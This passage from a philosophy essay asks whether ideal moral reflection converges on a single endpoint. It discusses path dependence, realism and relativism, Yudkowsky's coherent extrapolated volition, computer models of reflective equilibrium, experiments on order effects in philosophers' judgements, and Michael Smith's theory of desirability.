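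In principle, we could test whether a disagreement comes from people's starting values or from their paths by having the same people reflect again with the arguments in a different order. Suppose a thousand people reflect, and 500 end up with each view. If starting values explain the whole split, everyone will reach the same view the second time. If everyone had an even chance of reaching either view, about 500 people will change sides. The totals will be about the same in both cases, but in the second case Rosa can't say that her conclusion expresses what she cared about all along, because the opposite conclusion would have had just as good a claim to express it.

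### Is any of the endpoints right?

The best argument that there is no truth about retribution is that Vera and Rosa know all the facts and reason faultlessly, so if one of them is mistaken, nothing she could learn would show it. Carlsmith has some sympathy for a similar thought. If there are no independent values, then someone with full information has nothing left to learn from the world and must decide the rest for themselves.

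However, this argument assumes that ideal reasoners would find the moral truth if there were one, which a robust realist denies. It also applies only to the questions on which the endpoints differ. If Vera and Rosa agree that it's wrong to torture children for fun, their disagreement about retribution is no reason to doubt that.

A robust realist can say that Rosa is right and Vera is wrong, or the other way round. This has the advantage of taking both of them at their word, since they contradict each other and neither thinks she is reporting something that is only true for her. In a comment under the essay, Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of realism about value. On the internalist kind, value is independent of your attitudes, but your idealised attitudes always converge on it. On the externalist kind they don't always, so you might reflect perfectly and still miss the truth. (Reflection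 would still be your best shot at it.)

Externalist realism makes sense of some possibilities that are awkward for other views. Carlsmith imagines an idea so infectious that it takes over every version of him on the way to full information, however hard he tries to avoid it, but is still wrong. If his idealised attitudes determine what is valuable for him, it's hard to see what "wrong" could mean here. An externalist realist avoids this problem, but has to admit that nobody may ever be able to tell which endpoint is right. This is especially uncomfortable if the endpoints depend on the path. Vera would then know that she could have ended up in Rosa's position, just as confident as she is now, and she would have little reason to think that her own path happened to lead to the right endpoint.

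Perhaps the process of reflection has gone wrong instead. Another commenter on Armstrong's post, DanielLC, took this view of value drift, writing that if his extrapolated opinion was just the result of chaotic drift, he was extrapolating it wrong. People react the same way in other fields. When two surveyors get different heights for the same mountain, they check their instruments and often find the fault.

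But surveyors have a mountain to measure, and someone who doesn't believe in independent moral facts has no equivalent. They need another way to say which process of reflection is correct, and Carlsmith finds problems with all the obvious candidates. One could require people to reflect calmly, with vivid imagination and plenty of empathy, but then one has to explain why they should reflect calmly rather than in the heat of emotion. Each added requirement seems to bring in a value judgement that the facts don't support by themselves.

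If each person instead chose how to reflect, their choice might depend on incidental circumstances. For Bob, in Carlsmith's example, these might include the weather, what he had for breakfast, and which books he read in which order. If somebody asks Bob which of these situations best represents his real plan for working out his values, his answer might depend on the same kinds of circumstances. Using the process that Bob would choose after ideal reflection doesn't solve the problem, because that requires knowing what ideal reflection is. Endorsing the process afterwards isn't enough either, since a brainwasher who can make someone love paperclips can probably also make them endorse the brainwashing.

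Path dependence can be removed by fixing the order in which people hear the arguments. If everyone had to hear them in alphabetical order, each person would have a single endpoint, leaving aside moods and other accidents. But nobody would think that this gave Vera's endpoint any more authority.

### Several right answers

Larks's suggestion that morality could be disjunctive avoids having to choose one endpoint of reflection as the correct one. The Babylonian method for finding square roots shows how this might work. Applied to 2, the method reaches 1.4142136 from any positive starting number and −1.4142136 from any negative one. It works perfectly in both cases, and both endpoints are correct answers to the question of which numbers square to 2, as they were before anybody invented the method.

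Some moral questions plausibly have several right answers too. A country has to choose a side of the road to drive on, and either will do. Someone with money to give away may be free to choose between several good causes. A realist can accept this, and even say it's an objective fact that each option is permissible.

Vera's and Rosa's views, unlike the two square roots, contradict each other. Vera thinks it's wrong to punish people just to make them suffer, and Rosa thinks justice demands it. If the truth is that either practice is permissible, they are both mistaken. Disjunctive morality works much better when the endpoints are different ways of living than when they include views about what everyone must do.

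One could also say that it's indeterminate whether wrongdoers deserve to suffer. As Carlsmith points out, there are bald people, even though there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. Philosophers sometimes handle vague words with a rule that is easy to apply to moral claims. A moral claim would be true if it holds at every endpoint of reflection, false if it holds at none, and indeterminate otherwise. It would then be true that torturing children for fun is wrong, and indeterminate whether retribution is good.

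Carlsmith is fairly sympathetic to this sort of tolerance. His possible idealised selves may value very different things that he can't understand, but he doubts that many would try to maximise helium or eat as many bricks as they can. If no remotely plausible idealised self would devote its life to eating bricks, it would be a mistake for him to do so.

This view depends heavily on words like "remotely plausible", though. A single bizarre endpoint would make nearly every moral claim indeterminate, so somebody has to decide which endpoints count. A judge who has to sentence a burglar tomorrow also gets no help from hearing that it's indeterminate whether the burglar deserves to suffer.

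### Right for whoever gets there

Relativists can say that retribution is good relative to Rosa and not relative to Vera. Carlsmith discusses one such view, idealizing subjectivism. On this view, something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, the person would have the right sort of attitude to it, such as wanting or endorsing it, after some process of idealisation. The "and because" excludes the realist view that ideal reasoners detect independent values.

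Much of the appeal of idealizing subjectivism is that it allows people to be wrong about what is good without requiring values that are independent of their attitudes. In Carlsmith's example, Alfred wants his puppy Doggo to be happy, but Doggo is a simple robot without consciousness. If Alfred knew, he would stop caring about Doggo's happiness. So making Doggo "happy" isn't valuable relative to Alfred, although he thinks it is.

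An obvious problem for relativism is that some perfectly coherent agents would maximise suffering or eat bricks, and relative to them this would be no mistake. Path dependence adds a further problem. Relativism can easily allow Rosa and Vera to value different things after ideal reflection, but if Vera's own reflection could end in several places, there is no single attitude she would have. A relativist could make value relative to both a person and a path. But then whether retribution is good for Vera today depends on which stories she will hear first over the next ten thousand years, and it's hard to believe she is asking about that when she wonders whether burglars deserve to suffer. Relativism is therefore a much better response to disagreement between people than to disagreement between one person's possible futures.

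Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Meaning of Right*, tries to avoid making morality depend on whatever someone comes to want. He uses "right" for a fixed standard that includes whether anyone dies, whether people are happy and in control of their lives, and whether there is justice. If a pill made him want to kill people, killing would still be wrong by this standard. If three people find a pie and one of them, a psychopath, insists on having all of it, the fair division is still a third each. Yudkowsky hopes that ordinary human beings share most of the standard, but he does not extend this hope to every possible mind.

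If Rosa and Vera have different standards, they mean different things by "right", even though they seem to disagree. It is also unclear how fixed the standard is. Yudkowsky includes in it the arguments that would move him if he heard them, and suggests that two people who argue about morality may be approximating what they would believe if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think. Marcello's objection applies here too. If Yudkowsky's mood or the order of the arguments affects which ones move him, his description fits more than one standard.

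Carlsmith eventually gives up looking for one authoritative version of himself. He treats his possible idealised selves as advisers he can trust to different degrees, and thinks he has to create his values partly by choosing. He would think so even if every process led to the same place. When a friend worried that his own idealised self might turn out to be like the Harry Potter villain Voldemort, Carlsmith replied that the friend could simply reject that self. This makes the number of endpoints less important, since even a single one wouldn't bind anybody. But it's unclear what would keep such choices from being arbitrary, and Carlsmith says he hasn't worked this out.

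### Acting only on what people agree on

CEV is a way to live with several endpoints rather than a theory of which one is right. Unpredictability ("spread") and self-contradiction ("muddle") weaken a wish to prevent something less than they weaken a wish to bring something about. In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80% chance that humanity's very distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for no reason that anyone today could understand. He doesn't think this justifies filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it's probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

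A later account of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the simpler example that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, even if they agreed on little else. In a comment on Armstrong's post, TsviBT applied the same idea to a single person, whose extrapolated values would include only what they would want under pretty much any reasonable extrapolation, such as an end to involuntary death. This is a sensible answer to Marcello if the aim is to avoid doing harm.

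But chance alone can produce some agreement, so we should not treat the agreement that remains as a discovery. Suppose five people answer a thousand yes/no questions by tossing coins. The chance that all five give the same answer to a question is 2 × (½)⁵, or one in sixteen, so they will all agree on about 62 questions. Anyone who saw only those 62 would think the five had remarkably similar values. To measure convergence, we have to count the other 938 questions too.

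The filter isn't neutral between values, either. Yudkowsky expected some wishes to cohere because the hatreds of hostile peoples cancel out, while the wishes of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who love everyone, add up. That may be very good for anyone who has to live with the result. But goodwill towards everyone has this advantage simply because it doesn't single anyone out. Ten people who each hate a different neighbour won't produce a joint wish, whether or not any of the neighbours deserves to be hated.

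Yudkowsky said that the programmers must not force wishes to cohere by answering a different question. But he would let them try plausible definitions of "want" until one gave a coherent output, as long as they tried only a few and someone checked the answer. If each definition had a 10% chance of producing coherence by luck, the chance that at least one would do so is 27% with three definitions and 81% with sixteen. The search may be harmless as a way to build an AI, but anyone who cites its result as evidence of convergence also has to report the definitions that failed.

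Yudkowsky also noted that it may be easier to predict a planet's wishes than one person's. An AI might be 99% confident, for example, that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition. This can happen even if everyone's reflection is path-dependent, so a stable percentage doesn't imply that each person's values are stable. If each of eight billion people independently had an 80% chance of ending up with Tom's view, the total would almost certainly be within two thousandths of a percentage point of 80%, but nobody could say where Vera would end up. Real people influence one another, so the total would be less predictable than that.

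### Realism by degrees

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has proposed treating moral realism as a matter of degree instead of a yes-or-no question. He asks how far people's values would converge as they got better concepts for understanding the world and restated their old values in the new terms. The scale runs from a realist end, where even very different values would end up close together, to an anti-realist end, where similar values would end up far apart.

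One of Ngo's examples is an egoist who comes to accept Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree. On this view, the egoist has no single future self to care about, so he starts to care somewhat about people who are partly him, and his values move closer to a utilitarian's. In another example, two people who both oppose coercion come to think of the mind as a collection of parts with different aims. One of them decides that it counts as coercion when her conscience bullies the other parts with guilt, so she goes easier on herself. The other continues to worry only about coercing other people. They now disagree more than before, even though both have learned the same thing.

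On Ngo's scale, three endpoints are closer to one than to a million. The scale also helps people focus on questions they can investigate, such as how a given discovery would change someone's values. But it doesn't measure realism as defined here. Moral facts could exist even if values diverged because most people missed those facts, and values could converge completely without any independent facts. Ngo also has to exclude unreasonable ways of revising values, because otherwise some people could ignore the new concepts. He proposes to judge reasonableness by whether different standards of it would converge. If they don't, he accepts that any way of revising values is allowed. He is more hopeful about convergence in standards of rationality than in moral values, which he has argued are at the divergent end of the scale.

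Lukas Gloor, who criticised Armstrong's post, has a view that is easier to compare with realism. He thinks there are moral facts in a weak sense, based on what people would agree on, but that these facts leave many moral questions underdetermined, and further reflection need not settle them. He thinks so mainly because ethical discussions keep getting stuck at the same points, where people have different goals in life. A realist he was debating suggested that ethics might have an objective core, perhaps in axiology, the theory of what makes outcomes good, with the rest of morality built on top. Gloor replied that axiology was where he was most confident that people would not converge.

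Which of them is right matters a great deal. If people agreed about which outcomes are good and differed only over how to divide the work of bringing them about, most of morality would be settled. If they agreed about promises and murder but not about whether it's good to create more happy people, the open questions would affect some of the largest decisions anyone could face. Gloor and his opponent could therefore both say that morality is partly objective while holding almost opposite views about which parts are.

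### When one endpoint gets nearly everyone

Counting endpoints can be very misleading. Suppose there are 51, and Tom's view attracts 95% of starting points while the other fifty views share the remaining 5% equally, so each attracts one in a thousand. Two randomly chosen people would end up together about 90% of the time, because 0.95² + 50 × 0.001² ≈ 0.903. The basin entropy is only about 0.57 bits, compared with 5.67 bits if all 51 basins were the same size. Among eight billion people, 400 million would still dissent, with eight million at each of the small endpoints.

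The size of the basins matters more than their number for predicting what people will come to believe, but it's less obvious that size matters for truth. A relativist has no reason to care about it, since eight million people can have their own moral truth as easily as 7.6 billion can. If moral truth requires every ideal reasoner to agree, 95% is not enough, and anyone who lowers the requirement to 95% has to justify choosing that threshold over 96%. For a robust realist, popularity doesn't make Tom's view true, though its large basin might be evidence for it if true views are generally easier to reach than false ones.

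The 95% figure also depends on which starting points are counted. If it is a percentage of the people alive today, it can change without anyone finding a new argument. Suppose the people who start in one of the small basins are one in a thousand, double in number every generation and pass on their starting values, while the rest of the population stays the same size. After ten generations, they will be just over half of humanity, and Tom's endpoint will have lost its majority because of a difference in birth rates. Counting all possible starting points instead would remove the influence of birth rates, but nobody knows how to weigh one possible set of values against another.

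The 95% figure means more if it describes the paths each person's reflection could take. Suppose each person has a 95% chance of ending up with Tom's view and a 0.1% chance of ending up with each of the others. Someone who reaches one of the other views then knows that she would very probably have agreed with Tom if she had met the arguments in a different order, and this ought to worry her. She might still be right if her unusual path gave her an insight that people on the common paths miss, but she would need to say what the insight was. If instead 5% of people disagree with Tom however often they reflect, they have no reason to regard their views as accidents, and they can learn from the 95% only that most people are different from them.

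Yudkowsky was willing to let such a majority decide some things. He thought the extrapolated wishes of 95% of humanity might rightly affect people who had never consented, such as infants, whose own wishes at six months might not include growing up into human beings. He also accepted that he might belong to a 5% minority of pure libertarians who would have wanted him to build something else. He argued that no programmer should settle such questions for everyone, and this argument would hold even if the 5% were right.

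## Does reflection reach a single endpoint in simulations and experiments?

Nobody can observe a person reflecting for ten thousand years, but several philosophers have written computer models of reflective equilibrium, and others have tested how stable people's moral judgements are when they reflect. Much of the modelling responds to the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, who argued in 2010 that reflective equilibrium need not lead people to the same views.

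The method begins with whatever a person already thinks. If Vera and Tom start with different judgements, each can reach an equilibrium without making any mistake, and they may still disagree. Kelly and McGrath ask first whether one person would reach a unique equilibrium, and second whether different people would all reach the same one. A yes to the second question requires a yes to the first, because if Vera could reach two different equilibria, nothing guarantees that she will reach the same one as Tom. But each person could have a unique equilibrium that differs from other people's. Kelly and McGrath grant for the sake of argument that each person's equilibrium is unique, and argue that people would still reach different ones because they start with different judgements.

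They also suggested that people should begin only with judgements they are already justified in holding. This would rule out some strange starting points, but it exposes the method to a familiar complaint. *Reflective equilibrium and moral objectivity* (2017) reports that critics have long said the method either leads to relativism or is a disguised form of intuitionism, roughly the view that we can know some moral truths without inferring them from anything else. If Vera's starting judgements have to be justified before she begins, then the justification for her final views comes in large part from whatever justified those judgements, and less from fitting them together.

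### A score for reflection

It's hard to say whether reflective equilibrium leads people to the same views when the method is described only by a metaphor of fit. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns it into a procedure that a computer can follow. The model has a fixed list of sentences about a topic, the negation of each, and a fixed list of valid arguments connecting them. A person's commitments, C, are the sentences she accepts. She can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may contain less obvious contradictions. Her theory, T, is a set of sentences that serve as principles. It must be fully consistent, and its content is everything that follows from it.

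Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives an example with four sentences based on the trolley problem. Vera starts out accepting three of them. She thinks that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages from a mob, and that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five. She also thinks that a bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five. The fourth sentence is a general principle she has no view on yet: you must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. This principle implies her judgements about the judge and the bridge but contradicts the one about diverting the trolley.

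The model scores each combination of commitments and theory, given the original commitments C₀:

Z(C, T | C₀) = a × A(C, T) + s × S(T) + f × F(C | C₀)

The weights a, s and f add up to 1. Freivogel uses 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10.

A, or account, measures how well the theory's content matches the person's commitments. The penalty is one point for each sentence on which they contradict each other, one point for each commitment the theory leaves out, and 0.3 for each implication of the theory that the person hasn't accepted. The model divides the total penalty by the number of sentences, squares the result and subtracts it from 1. Because of the squaring, a small mismatch barely lowers A but a large one lowers it substantially.

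S, or systematicity, is higher when a few principles imply a lot. A theory with only one principle gets the maximum of 1. F, or faithfulness, works like account, with one penalty point for each original commitment that the person has dropped or reversed and none for new commitments.

The person improves her score by alternating between two steps. She keeps her commitments fixed and chooses the theory that gives the highest score, then keeps that theory fixed and chooses the commitments that give the highest score. She stops when neither step changes anything.

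Vera could begin by making her three judgements her theory. This theory would fit them well, but it scores only 0.909 because using three principles for three judgements is not very systematic. If she adopts the general principle instead, the contradiction over the trolley adds a penalty of 1, and the principle itself, which she hasn't yet accepted as a commitment, adds 0.3. Account is therefore 1 − (1.3/4)², or about 0.894. Systematicity and faithfulness are both 1, so the total is 0.942. This is the higher score, so she adopts the principle.

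Now she revises her commitments. If she accepts the principle and still thinks the bystander may divert the trolley, the score rises to 0.966. If she suspends judgement about the trolley, it rises to 0.991. If she reverses her judgement, account rises to 1 and faithfulness falls to 1 − (1/4)², or 0.9375, for a total of 0.994. So she concludes that the bystander must let the five workmen die. After this, neither step can improve the score.

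Many people would say that Vera should have given up the principle instead, and the weights explain why she didn't. With the principle in place, keeping her old judgement would reduce account by exactly as much as reversing it reduces faithfulness, so the choice depends only on which has more weight. If faithfulness had more, Vera would keep the judgement and accept the contradiction. Neither weighting involves a factual or logical mistake, and Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the right weights are part of the method, vary with the topic or are up to the person.

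### Where the process stops

The process stops at a state called a fixed point. A global optimum is a state with the highest score that any combination of commitments and theory could get from that starting point. The process always reaches a fixed point, because the score never falls and there are only finitely many states. But the fixed point may not be a global optimum, because each step changes only the theory or only the commitments, and sometimes a higher score requires changing both at once.

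This happened fairly rarely in the first tests. Beisbart and colleagues ran the process from 500 random starting points and found that 95% of the fixed points were global optima. When they varied the weights instead, the figure was 88%. Vera's final state also meets their stricter standard of full equilibrium, which is a global optimum where the commitments exactly match the content of the theory.

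The worked examples include both convergence and failure to converge. Two rival principles each imply some of the other sentences. Three starting points, one of them inconsistent, lead to the first principle. A fourth supports both principles equally, so it has two equally good endpoints, and the program picks one at random. Someone who started there could therefore end up with either principle, even with the same information and rules.

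### How often simulated people agree

Freivogel tested Kelly and McGrath's two questions on a much larger scale. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences and gave each set two random starting points, for a total of 26,000 simulations. Just over half (13,621) reached at least one full equilibrium. He focused on these because critics can't fairly blame the method for results that fall short of its own standard.

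Of the starting points that reached a full equilibrium, 77% reached only one. In 2,444 pairs, both starting points led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of those pairs (27%) they led to the same one. So simulated people who reached a full equilibrium usually had a single endpoint, but it usually differed from one person to another.

Freivogel considers 27% respectable, given that the starting points and arguments were random. In separate simulations, he found that a typical set of arguments had 22 full equilibria. If all 22 were equally likely, two people would reach the same one 4.5% of the time. This comparison is rough because some endpoints attract many more starting points than others, but it suggests that 27% is more than a model with no tendency to converge would produce.

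He also measured weaker kinds of agreement. Two sets of commitments are compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction. Reflection raised the share of compatible pairs from 7% to 31%, which left more than two thirds still contradicting each other. Of the pairs that began incompatible, 27% became compatible, while 17% of those that began compatible became incompatible. By a finer measure, which counts the sentences on which two people differ, similarity increased only slightly.

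Some critics suspect that reflective equilibrium could justify almost anything. To test this, Freivogel ran a model of the process for each of 30 sets of arguments, starting from all 2,186 possible sets of commitments. Typically, about 870 of these starting points led to a full equilibrium, and together they reached only 22 different equilibria. Most sets of moral views would therefore not survive reflection in the model.

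However, in all 30 cases, every individual sentence appeared in at least one full equilibrium, and so did its negation. Freivogel isn't worried by this, because it almost never happened from a single starting point (8 times in 30,879 simulations). He thinks that people who reach drastically different views should take their disagreement as a reason to reflect further, which the simulated people can't do. He concludes that reflective equilibrium is a pluralist method that can justify several incompatible views, but not just any view.

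That seems right about whole packages of views, but whether cruelty is wrong is a question about one sentence. If a moral claim were true only when it held at every endpoint, no sentence in Freivogel's simulations would be true, partly because he included every possible starting point. The human equivalent would include people who begin by approving of torture and disapproving of kindness. If the starting points were more like those of actual people, some sentences might well hold at every endpoint.

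### What the agreement comes from

Freivogel thinks the simulated people come to agree more because they all prefer systematic theories, which leaves them fewer theories to choose from. When he varied the weight on systematicity, the share of compatible endpoints was low at low weights and high at high weights. Armstrong's claim about attractors needed this kind of test, and in the model much of the agreement does come from the process of reflection. That would be good if moral truth were simple, but we can't learn from the model whether it is.

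The simulated people have no moral truth to find, because the seven sentences have no content and a random generator produced the arguments. The simulations therefore show that a shared set of arguments and a shared preference for simplicity can produce some agreement without any moral facts. Anyone who cites agreement among real people as evidence of moral facts has to show that it goes beyond what these shared influences would produce. In his dissertation, *Virtuously Circular* (2023), Freivogel deliberately leaves open whether reflective equilibrium fits better with realism or with constructivism.

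Applying the percentages themselves to human beings would be a mistake. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the original model and three variants with 12 to 18 sentences. The results depended heavily on the weights and other details of the setup, and full equilibria were rather rare overall. They found no solid basis for extrapolating to larger topics. A reconstruction of one famous article about the trolley problem needs 25 sentences, so each revision of the commitments would mean comparing roughly 850 billion possible sets.

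One of their results shows how much can depend on the weights. In two of the variants, each additional mismatch adds the same penalty, however large the total penalty already is. If account has more weight than faithfulness in these variants, the commitments in every global optimum match the theory perfectly. If faithfulness has more weight, the person never gives up any of her original commitments. So if one person gave account a weight of 0.34 and faithfulness 0.33, and another did the reverse, the first could give up convictions to fit a theory while the second never would. Real people presumably aren't so sharply divided, but they may well differ in how much they are willing to give up.

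Freivogel and Cacean also tried versions in which people can change only one sentence at a time. These versions are closer to how people think, but they generally reached the global optimum less often, and did worse as the number of sentences grew. People who reflect piece by piece may therefore still disagree because they are stuck short of the global optimum, even if they would agree after a more thorough revision.

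The model also leaves out much of what happens when people reflect. Nobody in it holds one conviction more firmly than another, thinks of a new argument or talks to anyone. It covers only what people accept, not what they want, so even perfect agreement in the model would not be the convergence in desires that Smith needs. The model can still show that some general claims are false, such as the idea that people who reason consistently from the same arguments must end up with the same principles.

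### Agreeing on one principle for different reasons

Lohse (2024), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, adapted the model to find out when people with different moral outlooks are likely to share political principles, as Rawls hoped they could. Each simulated citizen started with views on some of twelve moral questions, and could come to accept any of four general moral doctrines and one political conception of justice. Lohse ran 70,000 simulations with different logical connections between the doctrines and the political conception.

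When all four doctrines implied the political conception, citizens accepted it about 75% of the time. They never accepted it when all four doctrines contradicted it, or even when all four were neutral. The neutral result supports Rawls's assumption that each doctrine must give its followers a positive reason to accept the shared principles, not just permit them to.

Lohse points out that the neutral case may be misleading. None of the twelve starting questions was about politics, so a citizen whose doctrine contained nothing about the political conception had no other reason to accept it. Real people have opinions about voting and free speech that don't come from their religion, and Lohse suggests adding such judgements to the model. Until someone does, the result mostly shows that people don't converge on a principle when nothing they believe supports it.

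### The same start, different endpoints

Kelly and McGrath explained disagreement by people's different starting points. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, think this explanation is incomplete, because people who start with the same principle and intuitions could still end up disagreeing. In their model, people consider cases one at a time. When an intuition clashes with a principle, a person can change the principle, apply it more or less strictly, ignore the intuition, or postpone the case. Each of these is a legitimate way to reflect, and each affects what happens afterwards.

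In the model, a case is a string of yes/no answers. Suppose Vera asks whether an offender meant to do harm, whether he was sane, whether he knew he was breaking the law, and whether he had done it before. Her paradigm of someone who deserves to suffer is YYYN, a sane person who knowingly and deliberately commits a first offence. Her principle covers this case and any case that differs from it in only one answer.

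She then hears about a drunk driver who has injured someone. He didn't mean to, but he was sane, knew he was breaking the law and had done it before, so his case is NYYY. Vera feels he deserves to suffer, but his case differs from her paradigm in two answers. She can include him by changing the paradigm to YYYY, a deliberate repeat offence, or to NYYN, an unintended first offence. Either change is as small as possible. The two new principles each cover five of the sixteen possible cases but share only two. Two copies of Vera who chose differently would now disagree about six cases, even though they started with the same principle, met the same case and had the same intuition about it.

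With ten simulated people who began with different principles, Baumgaertner and Lassiter found close to ten different equilibria on average. Starting everyone with the same principle increased agreement, but they still tended to diverge, and more so when they had intuitions about more of the cases. Every clash between an intuition and a principle gives people another chance to choose differently. They agreed much more often if they also considered the cases in the same order, ranked the features of cases in the same way and tended to resolve clashes in the same way, though agreement still wasn't guaranteed.

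People who usually responded to a clash by changing how strictly they applied their principle agreed more than those who usually changed the paradigm. But this convergence is unimpressive, because they had fewer possible endpoints and some became so strict that they accepted no cases at all, not even their own paradigm.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter say that they made equilibrium as easy to reach as they could, so real people should not be expected to do better. This is plausible for one person reaching equilibrium but less so for people reaching agreement. The model guarantees that everyone reaches an equilibrium by not letting them reopen cases they have decided. If Vera chooses NYYN, her principle says that a sane person who knowingly and deliberately reoffends does not deserve to suffer, while a first-time drunk driver does. A real person would probably notice how odd this is and reconsider.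 In the model, Vera avoids this result only if she has already judged the deliberate reoffender or has an intuition about him when his case comes up. The rule against reopening cases may therefore preserve accidents that real reflection would correct.

Another of their experiments comes closer to the realist's picture, in which intuitions respond to something real. The simulated people felt inclined to accept a case only if it had a certain key feature, and to reject it only if it lacked that feature. This made agreement more likely when they had intuitions about very few cases, but made no noticeable difference when they had intuitions about more than a tenth of the cases. A principle in the model covers everything within a certain distance of a paradigm. If distance just counts the features that differ, no such principle picks out exactly the cases with the key feature, so the simulated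 people couldn't have stated the pattern even if they had noticed it. That might make the result less discouraging for a realist, who would expect more evidence to make the truth easier to find.

Their main point against Kelly and McGrath doesn't depend on these details. In Freivogel's simulations, which use a very different model, 23% of the starting points that reached a full equilibrium could reach more than one. Kelly and McGrath were therefore too generous when they granted that each person has a unique equilibrium. Neither model lets people talk to each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that people who discussed their views would agree much faster, as judges do when they have to respect earlier rulings. Agreement would then be more common, but it might also depend on whose ruling came first.

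### Philosophers and the order of cases

Order also affects the judgements of real people, including those who reflect on morality for a living. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral scenarios in different orders. The order changed judgements by a similar amount in all groups. For instance, people were more likely to give the same judgement of pushing a man off a bridge and diverting a trolley if they considered the push first.

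The order of the scenarios also influenced which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. One of these was the doctrine of double effect, which says that using someone's death as a means to save others is worse than causing it as a side effect. This matters for reflective equilibrium because a principle that someone adopts due to the order of the scenarios can then shape their judgements about other cases. The evidence for this effect on principles is less clear than the evidence about the scenarios themselves, because the effect appeared for only some principles and non-philosophers showed the opposite pattern.

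The philosophers might have answered too quickly. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested this with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and imagine different versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Participants rated two trolley cases in random order, on a scale from extremely good to extremely bad.

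Participants also answered questions in which only the wording varied. In one, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. The first programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the second has a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read instead that 600 people would die under the first programme, which is the same outcome. People generally prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

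Both the order and the wording substantially affected the philosophers, who were no less susceptible than the other academics. The instructions to reflect didn't reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who knew this kind of case, said they were experts on it or said they already had a stable opinion. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later research has confirmed the findings about philosophers.

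Poor reasoning skills are an unlikely explanation. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention an earlier study in which philosophers did unusually well on maths problems with tempting wrong answers. Other researchers found that both philosophers and non-philosophers judged a scenario differently when it was about themselves rather than somebody else. The effect was about the same size in both groups but ran in opposite directions, so philosophical training may sometimes change the direction of a bias without reducing it.

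These experiments are evidence against ordinary reflection quickly removing the influence of order. They also suggest that a realistic model should let people meet cases one at a time, as Baumgaertner and Lassiter's does, instead of all at once. But fifteen seconds is very short, and the participants had no chance to discuss the cases or to see how they would have answered in another order. The experiments compared groups on one occasion and didn't follow anyone over time. An order effect also means only that some people answer differently, and many may give the same answer in either order. The differences might disappear after a week of argument or grow as people built principles on them.

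People who said they had a stable opinion gave answers that depended on order and wording as much as other people's did. This still counts against the hope that people can tell by introspection when they have reached an endpoint.

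## Could moral truth consist in what ideal reasoners would agree on?

On the constitutive claim, moral truth consists in facts about what ideal reasoners would conclude. There could be such facts even if real people never reach an endpoint of reflection, or don't know it when they do. Michael Smith defended a well-known version of this claim in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He still accepts much of that version, but he has withdrawn his original argument that ideal reasoners would agree.

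### What Smith argued in 1994

Smith was trying to reconcile three claims. The first is that morality is objective. The second is that moral judgements have some necessary connection to motivation, so it would be odd for someone to judge sincerely that she ought to help and feel no pull towards helping. The third, from David Hume, is that a belief can't move anybody to act without a desire. These claims seem to conflict because a judgement about an objective fact looks like a mere belief, which on Hume's view shouldn't motivate anyone by itself.

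Smith's solution was to treat moral facts as facts about what people would want if their desires were immune to reasoned criticism. He calls those things desirable, and he thinks an action is justified when it brings about something desirable. A thief's actual desire for money explains why he broke into a house without justifying the break-in.

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) reviews the kinds of criticism he had in mind. People can be wrong about how to get what they want, as Fred was when he asked for box A. They can want a means more strongly than its chances of success warrant. They can fail to want something only because they have never vividly imagined it. Their desires can also be too narrow or fit together badly. None of these criticisms refers to special moral properties. This mattered to Smith because he wanted moral facts to fit into the world that science describes.

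But people can pass all these tests and still want different things. Tom wants nobody to suffer, Rosa wants wrongdoers to suffer, and both sets of desires may be general and coherent. If each person's desires settled what is desirable for that person, the result would be relativism. Smith also thought that such desires would be arbitrary, because they would depend on what each person happened to start with. So he added the requirement that something is desirable only if everyone would want it once their desires were immune to reasoned criticism. On this view, if ideal reasoners wouldn't converge, nothing is desirable, and nobody has a normative reason (a reason that would justify them) to do anything.

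If moral truth is what everyone would agree on, "everyone" has to include every possible agent. Smith imagines that all the people who actually exist want only for the world to contain as much pleasure as possible. They would agree, but only because nobody with other desires happened to exist. In another possible world everyone might want something else, and the moral facts there would be different. Moral truth would then still be relative, though to possible worlds rather than to individuals.

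In this theory, ideal reasoners advise ordinary people, who needn't copy them. Suppose you care only about pleasure and pain, and you can resist a chocolate only by pinching yourself hard. Your ideal self would eat an apple instead without a struggle, because the apple brings more pleasure in the long run. But she might want you to have the chocolate if the pain of the pinch would outweigh that extra pleasure.

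### Would disagreement take away everyone's reasons?

Under this theory, if ideal reasoners failed to converge, Tom would have no reason to avoid pain, or to choose an ice cream he likes over one that disgusts him. Sobel found this hard to take seriously. Smith could soften the theory by requiring agreement only about the reason in question, so that a dispute over punishment would not remove the reason to avoid pain. Sobel thought the softened theory would avoid the absurdity but still be wrong, because Tom needs only to like chocolate more than vanilla to have a reason to choose it.

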